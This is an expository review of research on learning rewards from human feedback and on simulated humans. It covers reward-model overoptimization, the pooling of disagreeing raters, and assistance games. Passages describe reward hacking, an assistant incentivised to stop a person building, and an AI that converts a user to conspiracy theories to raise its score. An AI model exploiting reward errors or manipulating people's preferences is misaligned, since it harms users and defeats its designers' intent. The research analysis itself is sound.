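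Richer answers take more effort, so bits per minute of someone's time may be the useful measure in practice. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) assigned each feedback format an amount of effort and let a simulated robot choose where to ask and in which format until it had used up a fixed total. The robot had to learn to avoid side effects that its designer had not mentioned, such as breaking vases. It needed less feedback to learn this from corrections than from simple approval or disapproval, but corrections required someone to watch it constantly. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in one environment and after them in another.

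Part of the advantage of corrections came from the robot's assumption that when a person replaces one of its moves, every move except the replacement is unacceptable in that situation. With four moves available, one correction therefore labels all four. If the person would have been equally happy with one of the other moves, the label on that move is false. A toy environment can understate the effort that rich feedback requires if its simulated human always fits such assumptions.

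### When a question uses up a turn

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, built a toy environment in which an AI must decide whether it is worth asking a person a question. It contains 16 slot machines. Each shows a 1 or a 0 with its own unknown probability, and the person likes a 1 on some machines and a 0 on others, to varying degrees. On each turn the AI either plays a machine, which earns between 0 and 1 depending on how well the result suits the person, or asks a yes-or-no question about one machine, which loses 1. The AI never sees its earnings, so it can learn what the person likes only by asking.

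The human's answers are noisy. The first answer about a machine carries about 0.28 bits of information and the hundredth carries less than 0.01, so the AI should ask less often as it learns.

One simple strategy is to explore for a fixed period and then always take the action that looks best. Jeon and Van Roy tried exploration periods of 3,200 and 16,000 turns, enough to try every machine and every question 100 and 500 times respectively. The AI lost a lot of reward while exploring, and it still sometimes settled on the wrong machine. Its regret, measured here against always playing the best machine, kept growing in proportion to time.

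Thompson sampling, a popular method that takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, does well on ordinary slot-machine problems. Here it never asks a question, because asking loses a point and playing a machine never does, so asking is never the best action for the current turn. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its regret also grows in proportion to time. The same happens if an AI is made to ask at fixed intervals forever, because it keeps losing points on answers it no longer needs.

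Information-directed sampling chooses actions to minimise the squared expected loss divided by the information gained, so it will accept a loss now if the action provides enough information. Its regret, averaged over ten random versions of the problem, grew roughly with the square root of the number of turns, so its loss per turn shrank towards zero.

Thompson sampling fails because asking a question uses up a turn. Even with no penalty for asking, a question would earn no reward, while every machine earns some on average, so the method still would not ask. If the experimenter let the AI ask as many questions as it liked between turns, it would learn the person's tastes and face an ordinary slot-machine problem, which Thompson sampling handles well. A toy environment that allowed this would therefore rank Thompson sampling among the good methods, even though it never asks when questions use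 up turns.

### Why stronger optimisation needs more feedback

A reward model trained on limited feedback is roughly right about the kinds of answers people have judged and less reliable about others. An AI that picks the better of two answers will rarely run into a serious error in the reward model, but one that picks the best of 10,000 may well find an answer that scores highly because the model is wrong about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a problem of using a learned model as a target. Optimisation shifts the AI's answers away from the kinds that the model scored accurately.

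Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a simulated human, because using people would have required too many labels. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human, and its scores defined the true reward. It was used to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against them while tracking the gold score.

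They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. For the method called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives d ≈ 3.2. The gold score followed these curves:

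best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the true reward improves at first, and β how quickly errors offset that improvement. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

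With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more labels led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline. Training on the same labels four times made no difference, but using four times as many labels helped substantially, so the reward models were short of information rather than training.

Random errors in the learned reward may not be enough to reproduce the decline in a toy environment. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose learned reward is 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Half the apparent gain is error, but further optimisation never makes the expected result worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data.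 For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher, however long they became. A toy environment with only a few options, all covered by the feedback, can't reproduce this.

Unlike a person, the gold model is always consistent, and its preferences are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people mark as better and what they want. Because the gold and learned models are similar systems, they may also share errors, which could make the decline look milder than it would be with people.

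Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. That study replaced the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

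Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one that combines it with optimisation pressure:

largest possible gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The M term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so the comparisons give the learner no information about any other answer. The learner can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the maximum of a set of normally distributed numbers grows very slowly with the size of the set. If p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. The permitted divergence should grow just as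 slowly, since a larger divergence risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the data could not distinguish the two. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. A curve this smooth makes a threshold at 2,000 comparisons unlikely, so that number may be specific to Gao and colleagues' older models. Aouad and colleagues have not tested their rule on human preferences.

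### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AIs need to communicate when they care about many things at once. There are N participants and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The participants start with different beliefs and private information about which state they are in, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They finish when, with high probability, every pair's expectations differ by at most ε on every objective.

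Nayebi proves that, with M objectives and N participants, some objectives and starting beliefs require at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, however rational the participants are and however much computing power they have. For one person, one AI, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, this is about 2,700 bits, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. That number is manageable, since Gao and colleagues' 100,000 comparisons could carry up to 100,000 bits. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or participants is enormous.

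A stronger bound also depends on D, the number of possible states:

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

Here ν measures how far apart the participants' beliefs are at the start. Twenty yes-or-no features produce about a million states, so with ν = 0.5, one person and one AI might need about 2 million bits for a single objective. This bound assumes that each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and that the participants first reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular procedure.

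Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits errors in its reward, is inevitable in large state spaces. But the theorems show only that no method is efficient in every case, which leaves open whether human values are one of the hard cases. Nayebi's model also assumes that everyone evaluates the same objectives and disagrees only about the state of the world, whereas a value learner has to find out what the objectives are.

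The result about rare events seems more useful for designing toy environments. If two participants' beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-million event, a method that relies on random sampling may need about a million samples to detect the difference. A toy environment where every hazard is common would hide this problem. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous states and agreeing on a small set of values.

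### Are human values simple enough to learn?

A 2026 forum essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that people's values must already be a small set, or nobody could learn them. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels, and that the inconsistency of human values is a side effect of this compression. The argument relies on a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 work on learning from demonstrations:

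m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k the number of features the reward depends on, γ the discount factor, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a reward with 1,000 features requires about 20 billion demonstrations. A reward with ten features requires about 120 million, nearly 200 times fewer.

Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but the essay treats it as the number required. If ten features did require 120 million demonstrations, learning simple values would be hopeless too. Much of the total also comes from the long horizon. Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the total by a factor of 100 without making anyone's values simpler.

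The bit calculation, by contrast, gives a minimum. If each of 1,000 features has a weight with 64 equally likely values, the reward contains 6,000 bits, so a learner needs at least 6,000 comparisons. With ten features it needs at least 60. The figures of 6,000 comparisons and 20 billion demonstrations are much too far apart to show that complex values are unlearnable. Nayebi's first bound also grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. Both arguments give good reason to expect that fewer values are easier to learn, but neither shows a point where learning becomes impossible.

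Commenters on the essay questioned what counts as simple. One pointed to language models in which a few internal directions seem to control whether the model behaves well or badly. Another replied that such a direction works only because the model already has a concept of goodness. A model might also have a single direction for "elephant", but an alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing from that one number. This seems right, and it means the feedback a learner needs depends on what it already knows. An experimenter who gives the learner a short list of candidate rewards has supplied most of the information before the simulated human gives any feedback.

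The essay proposes a test that measures how well a learner predicts people's choices as it sees more of their comparisons. If values have about ten dimensions, improvement should slow sharply after about 150 comparisons. But a slowdown alone would be weak evidence of this. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the returns to more comparisons also diminish steeply, even though every answer has its own independent reward, which is about as far from low-dimensional as values can be. Before trying the test on people, researchers could check whether it can distinguish simulated humans whose rewards have ten features from ones whose rewards have 1,000.

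## Does one simulated human suffice, or must several disagree?

Most toy environments contain one simulated human, while developers train reward models on answers pooled from many people, who often disagree. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three well-known language-model projects that treated all their feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Whether one simulated human can represent many people depends on why those people disagree.

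### Careless people and people who want something else

Suppose 100 people compare routes A and B in the rug world, and A is better by 1 point for all of them. Sixty are careful (β = 5) and forty are distracted (β = 0.1). Together they choose A 81% of the time, so a learner that assumes one person with β = 1 estimates that A is better by 1.4 points. The learner overestimates the difference but still ranks the routes correctly. This also holds with more routes, provided the same mix of people judges every pair equally often.

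Now suppose the people want different things and nobody makes mistakes. Sixty people value A at 1 and B at 0, and forty value A at 0 and B at 10. In total, B is worth 400 points and A is worth 60. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for A than for B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An AI that maximises this reward always picks A.

The learner goes wrong because the Boltzmann formula describes a single person. Under this formula, someone who chooses A 60% of the time slightly prefers A and often slips, so the learner treats the forty people's answers as slips. More comparisons only bring the estimate closer to 0.41. A better algorithm would not help either, because the forty would have given exactly the same answers if they had valued B at 0.1, and A would then have been the better choice by 60 to 4.

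Oddly, mistakes can help pooling work. If everyone follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the sixty, who only weakly prefer A, pick B 27% of the time, while the forty almost never pick A. B then wins 56% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Once β exceeds about 1.6, A wins again. An experimenter could therefore report that pooling works or that it fails for the same population, depending on the choice of β.

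This fix also requires everyone to have the same β, because being more careful and caring more can produce the same choices. If the forty are in fact careful people (β = 10) who prefer B by only 1 point, the data look the same, but A is worth more in total, by 60 points to 40.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what ordinary reward fitting does when the answers come from a mixed group of people. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering, what instructions they received, or something they could see and the AI could not.

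They prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison:

Borda count of a = average over all options b of P(a beats b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each option any score. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them.

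With two options, the Borda winner is whichever the majority prefers, but a third option can change the result. Suppose we add C, which everyone likes slightly less than B, so the sixty rank the options A, B, C and the forty rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other two options 60% of the time, so its Borda count, averaged over those two, is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The learner now prefers B, although A would win a head-to-head vote against either B or C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, describes this as a known failure of the Borda count that RLHF inherits.

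B would win even if it were worth only 0.1 to the forty, so its win doesn't depend on how much they care. If the extra option had been a slightly worse version of A, A's count would have risen to 0.8. An experimenter should vary the list of options in a toy environment because it can decide the winner. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work on reweighting the comparisons to make the result robust to near-copies.

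People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretend to like C better than B, B's count drops to 0.4, C's is 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. A simulated human that always answers from its true reward never does this.

Some disagreement is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. An experimenter who simulates disagreement by adding such random tastes would therefore conclude that pooling is safe.

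Problems arise when some options divide people more than others. In one simulation, each option is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its number. Half the people value each remaining option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so its average value is still its number. But the option at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as the option at 0.4. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count and undervalued the divisive options.

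A more realistic case is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but a poor student who doesn't hear about the grant could lose much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

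### Learning a range of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores. One version estimates a mean μ and a spread σ for each option, and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version estimates a probability for each score on a fixed list. A wide range of scores warns the developer that hidden context may be affecting the answers.

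The researchers tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models were not given the criterion used for each comparison. The researchers took prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The "cautious" rows rank answers by the 1st percentile of their range of scores instead of the average.

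| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

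Learning a range of scores did not help by itself, and all of the improvement came from being cautious. But the method did detect the mixture. In the mean-and-spread version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and only 53% for the two combined.

The experiment tested reward models but did not train a chatbot on them. It also suited caution unusually well, because a harmful answer should lose even if it is very helpful. Caution wouldn't settle the choice between A and B in the 60/40 example, where each option is worth nothing to a large group. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method, including their own, can always rank options by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many comparisons it has.

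### Two fairness standards

Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a fair rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one option to another, the learned ranking does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the learner returns that ranking.

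In the three-option election, the learner already violates majority consistency, since the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the learner puts B first. The learner does satisfy unanimity, as the Borda count always does. But Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. With these rewards, the standard method violates both axioms, and so does every method that minimises a loss function of the usual convex shape.

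In a version of their example, sixty people like humour and detail equally, while forty others dislike humour and don't care about detail. All of them compare three answers, which score 3, 2 and 1 for humour and 2, 2 and 1 for detail, and a near-copy of each with 0.01 less humour. The copy of the third answer also has 0.02 more detail. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, because the sixty like the extra detail more than they miss the humour, and the forty prefer less humour.

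The learner ranks the original higher anyway. The sixty outvote the forty on humour, and humour accounts for nearly all the comparisons, so the fitted weights are about 0.26 for humour and 0.02 for detail. With those weights, losing a little humour matters more than gaining a little detail.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both axioms. It gives each option a point for every rival it beats by majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time taking the highest-scoring option that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule requires only the direction of each majority and the preferences on which people are unanimous, and a computer can apply it efficiently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the standard method on synthetic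 and real data.

In the humour example, each person loses 0.01 points because of the violation, which hardly matters. The axioms show that a ranking is wrong but not how much anyone loses, so an experimenter who cares about the loss has to measure it separately.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value of what the AI learns to do. A method's distortion is the worst case of this ratio over all possible populations. In the error-free 60/40 example, the AI delivers 0.6 points per person when 4 were available, a ratio of 6.7.

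They assume that each person values every option between 0 and 1 and follows the Boltzmann formula with the same β. The table shows their limits for unlimited data and no restrictions on what the AI may do. The limits in the middle column are for many options and one comparison per person.

| β | No method can guarantee a ratio below | Standard reward fitting never exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
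| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Loss is unavoidable because a strong preference and a much stronger one produce nearly the same comparisons, as with the person who always avoids the rug. For example, let β be 10, and suppose that about 5% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 95% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. In every comparison, each option is then chosen half the time, so the data can't identify A as the best option even though its average value is five times that of any other.

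In the table, pooling looks almost harmless for any population at β = 1, so an experimenter who tested only simulated humans with such a low β would miss the problem.

In practice, RLHF keeps the trained AI close to the original model, which can make the loss much larger. Suppose β is again 10, and nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while 3 people in 10,000 value only B. Most of the comparisons involve C, which beats both A and B almost every time. The few people who value B give it slightly more wins against C than A gets, so B receives a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never produces C and the AI has to stay close to that model, the AI chooses B, although A is worth over 300 times as much on average.

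This example is contrived, because C has to appear in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as A or B but hardly ever in the AI's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when people compare the same kinds of answers that the original model produces. They prove that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the ratio in the middle column. It looks for behaviour that no other permitted behaviour would beat in more than half of people's comparisons, rather than behaviour that maximises a single reward.

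### Choosing which person to ask

When people share a goal and differ only in reliability, a learner can benefit from choosing whom to ask, and the most reliable person isn't always the best choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains that a learner can infer how far apart two options are in value from a Boltzmann chooser's mistakes, but can learn only which option is better from someone who never errs.

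Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4 who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Their learner knew each teacher's β and asked the teacher whose answer it predicted would reduce its error most. Across 100 questions, it did better than learners that always asked the most reliable teacher or chose one at random. It asked reliable teachers first, to learn which features people liked, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much people liked them.

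Freedman and colleagues added a trade-off between asking and acting. On each turn, their simulated system either recommends a conference to a student or asks one of three professors which kind of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one almost at random (β = 0.01) and one almost perfectly (β = 50). Over 20 versions of the task, a planner that chose when to ask and whom to ask earned more reward than systems that explored for a fixed period and then stopped learning. The comparison favours the planner, because the fixed-period systems could ask only the almost-random professor, who is right just 52% of the time even when one paper type scores 8 and the other 1. In a fairer test, the same planner had to ask a randomly chosen professor each time, and it typically failed to find the best conference.

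Both studies leave the case of people with different goals to other research. In the 60/40 example, people have different goals, so asking another person doesn't give a better measurement of the same goal. A learner that judged reliability by agreement with the majority would also come to ignore the minority.

### How real people disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records 1,500 people born in 75 countries chatting with 21 language models and rating up to four answers to each opening message. In the US sample, even the most popular model would be a person's top choice only 45% of the time when shown with three other models picked at random. Rankings also varied by region, with one model rising seven places among participants in Africa and another falling seven places in Asia.

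Not all of this variation reflects different values. Randomly sampling 100 people was enough to reorder the top ten models, so some regional shifts may be due to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that PRISM participants disagreed with themselves.

If disagreement followed stable groups, an experimenter could simulate one person per group, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which had ten people judge the better action in each scenario, found that raters' tendency to favour actions showing a given trait was consistent across demographic groups, though its raters came mostly from the US and UK.

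How much raters disagree is also a poor guide to whether demographic groups explain the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares rater agreement across several datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings of toxic comments scored 0.27 and depended strongly on demographics, especially age. Ratings of chatbot safety scored 0.24, but demographics predicted them only weakly. Politeness ratings had the highest agreement, at 0.44, and still varied with race.

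Even when groups differ on average, the differences among people within them are much larger. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compares language models with real survey respondents, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. Two uniform blocs, as in the 60/40 example, are useful for exposing a failure, but they represent a population poorly. A more realistic simulation would give each person their own reward and let group membership shift it slightly.

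Data collection can also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that existing ways of collecting comparisons cannot reveal certain preferences. Its dataset, Community Alignment, covers five languages, and the answers people compared were deliberately made to differ from one another, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such datasets. A toy environment can have the same problem if both routes in every comparison cross the same amount of rug, because people who love the rug and people who hate it then give the same answers.

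*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that publishers should release each annotator's answers separately, because pooled labels reward a model for being decisive just as much when people disagree as when they agree. In the 60/40 example, if each person answered several times, separate answers would show the learner that sixty people always pick A and forty always pick B, so it could rule out a single indecisive person. It still wouldn't know how strongly either group preferred its choice.

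### Is the total the right target?

Calling A the wrong choice in the 60/40 example assumes that the AI should maximise total value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this aim. It argues that adding up preferences overlooks how contested and varied people's values are. It also objects that the usual methods confuse whether an answer meets a particular standard with whether someone prefers it all things considered. A rater might personally enjoy a biased answer and still think a news assistant shouldn't give it. The paper proposes building many AI systems and aligning each with norms that people agree it should follow.

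This is a strong objection to treating the total as the correct answer, but toy environments are still useful because the experimenter knows what every simulated person wants. They can therefore score the learner against any rule, such as the total, the majority's choice or the welfare of the worst-off person. They could also give each simulated person a list of acceptable norms and check whether the learner finds the ones on everyone's list. A method might do well under one rule and badly under another, which is a good reason to report results under several.

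No toy environment can show which rule is right. Agreement is also harder to simulate than preference, because people reach agreements by giving reasons and changing their minds, and a simulated human with a fixed reward does neither. Nayebi's bounds show that agreement also requires more communication as the number of people who must agree grows.

### When one simulated human is enough

One simulated human is enough if the finished system will learn from one person, as a household robot might learn its owner's preferences. It is also enough to show that a method misreads a bias, a false belief or a partial view. A method that draws the wrong conclusion from unlimited answers by one such person will draw the same conclusion from a thousand identical people.

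Research on whom to ask requires several simulated humans who share a reward but differ in reliability. If researchers claim that a learned reward represents what a group wants, the simulated humans must also want different things. Two types of person can be enough to expose a failure if the smaller group cares more, there are at least three options, and some options are more divisive than others. The experimenter should also try high and low values of β, and let β differ between people, because a low β shared by everyone can make pooling look safe. To estimate how much welfare a method would lose in practice, researchers need data on how strongly real people care, which comparisons alone do not supply.

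## Must the simulated human react to the AI that learns from it?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model that stood in for a person would give the same answer the same score throughout training. A simulated human like this is fixed, because its feedback depends only on the behaviour it is scoring. Real people also react to the learner. Someone who sees that a robot has misunderstood them may exaggerate to get the point across, which can help a value learner that expects it. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to want different things, which gives the learner a way to raise its score by changing the person instead of serving them.

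### Hints in the kitchen

An assistance game is a model of a person and an AI working together. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The AI therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to reveal this.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) works out how a person and a robot should behave if the person is a Boltzmann chooser who cares what the robot believes. In its cooking example, the person wants soup but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Soup also needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do, and salad also needs chopped spinach. On her second turn, the person waits. Someone who wanted salad and cared about the robot's belief would have added spinach, so the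 robot can conclude that she wants soup. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew which recipe she wanted doesn't draw this conclusion, and the meal fails even though she takes the same actions.

In their model, the person chooses actions by this rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, robot's belief, recipe))

Q is the total reward the team can expect from an action, given what the robot currently believes. An action that corrects the robot's belief has a higher Q, so the person teaches without having teaching as a separate goal. The problem is circular because the value of a hint depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on which hints the person finds valuable. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to find a rule for the person's choices and a rule for the robot's interpretation that are consistent with each other.

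The table shows how often the team cooked the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| Person's β | Person ignores the robot's beliefs, and the robot assumes this | Person accounts for the robot's beliefs, and the robot assumes this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the person is very noisy, but at β = 2.5 it helps about as much as removing all of the person's errors. These results are calculations with no human participants, and both columns are matched tests.

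The calculation can also have more than one consistent solution. If a person has a blue button and a red button, pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red object", and either convention would work equally well. People tend to settle on the obvious one. If the experimenter solves for the simulated human and the robot together, the two will always share a convention, even an odd one, so their success doesn't show that the robot would understand a person who wasn't part of the calculation.

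### A teacher who is not there

A robot that expects hints can mistake ordinary actions for them. Suppose a person is equally likely to want soup or salad, and starts by chopping either tomatoes or spinach. Someone who wants soup chops tomatoes. Someone who wants salad needs both, and if they aren't trying to teach the robot, they are equally likely to start with either. If they are trying to teach it, they always start with spinach, because that shows they want salad.

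After seeing the person chop tomatoes, the robot can either purée them or toast the bread. Puréeing gains 1 point if the person wants soup and loses 5 if they want salad, while toasting scores 0 either way. A robot that assumes the person isn't trying to teach it gives soup a probability of two-thirds, so it expects to lose 1 point by puréeing and toasts the bread. A robot that assumes the person is teaching it is certain they want soup, so it purées the tomatoes.

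| | Robot assumes no teaching | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person does not teach | 0 | −0.75 |
| Person teaches | 0 | 0.5 |

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proves that a robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching it always does worse than one that wrongly assumes the human is not. A human who teaches chooses actions that suit a robot expecting no teaching, so that robot does at least as well as it would without the teaching. When the human isn't teaching, the robot that expects no teaching has the correct model, so no other robot can do better.

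A fixed simulated human that never teaches will make a robot that reads human actions as hints look bad, and one that always teaches will make it look good. An experimenter comparing this robot with one that doesn't read hints needs to test each robot with both kinds of simulated human. Even those four tests may not settle which robot to use, since the study's predicted ranking did not hold with real people.

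### A building assistant meets sixteen people

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Both the person and the assistant gain a point for each block that either correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

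The researchers tried eight simulated builders for training the assistant. Two learned to maximise reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of which were played alone and half with an experienced player helping. The last three combined each imitator with a planner that looked ahead for reward but favoured moves to which the imitator gave high probability. The table compares the best of each kind with people. Lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what people did.

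| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitator with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers were far too good at building, while the imitators made small errors that accumulated until they fell behind. Imitators that also planned built about as fast as people. When the researchers trained an assistant with each simulated builder and tested it with all the others, the two reward maximisers produced the worst assistants and the planning imitators produced the best.

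An imitation model trained only on people building alone predicted what they did with a helper almost as well as one trained on people building with a helper (errors of 2.15 and 2.06). This is weak evidence, from five people, that having a helper did not much change how they built.

The researchers then trained an assistant with a planning imitator and tested it with 16 people. After one practice round, each person built a house four times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with a human expert. Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra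 blocks.

The simulated builder followed one rule throughout the assistant's training, but the rule took account of what the assistant had just built. This was enough to train an assistant that helped real people. The study doesn't show how much the quality of the simulated builder mattered to the 16 participants, because none of them worked with an assistant trained with a reward maximiser as the builder.

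Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to help a standard learning algorithm that was performing poorly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. A toy environment can reveal this incentive only if the AI's actions can get in the person's way.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

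An AI can also get in the way of what a person wants by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of decision-making so that the person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

In their simplest example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If doing nothing is always worth 0, the AI's total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that maximises the score Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Over ten steps, the verdict on converting him depends on which Bob is asked:

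| Who scores all ten steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 0 | +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | +1,000 |

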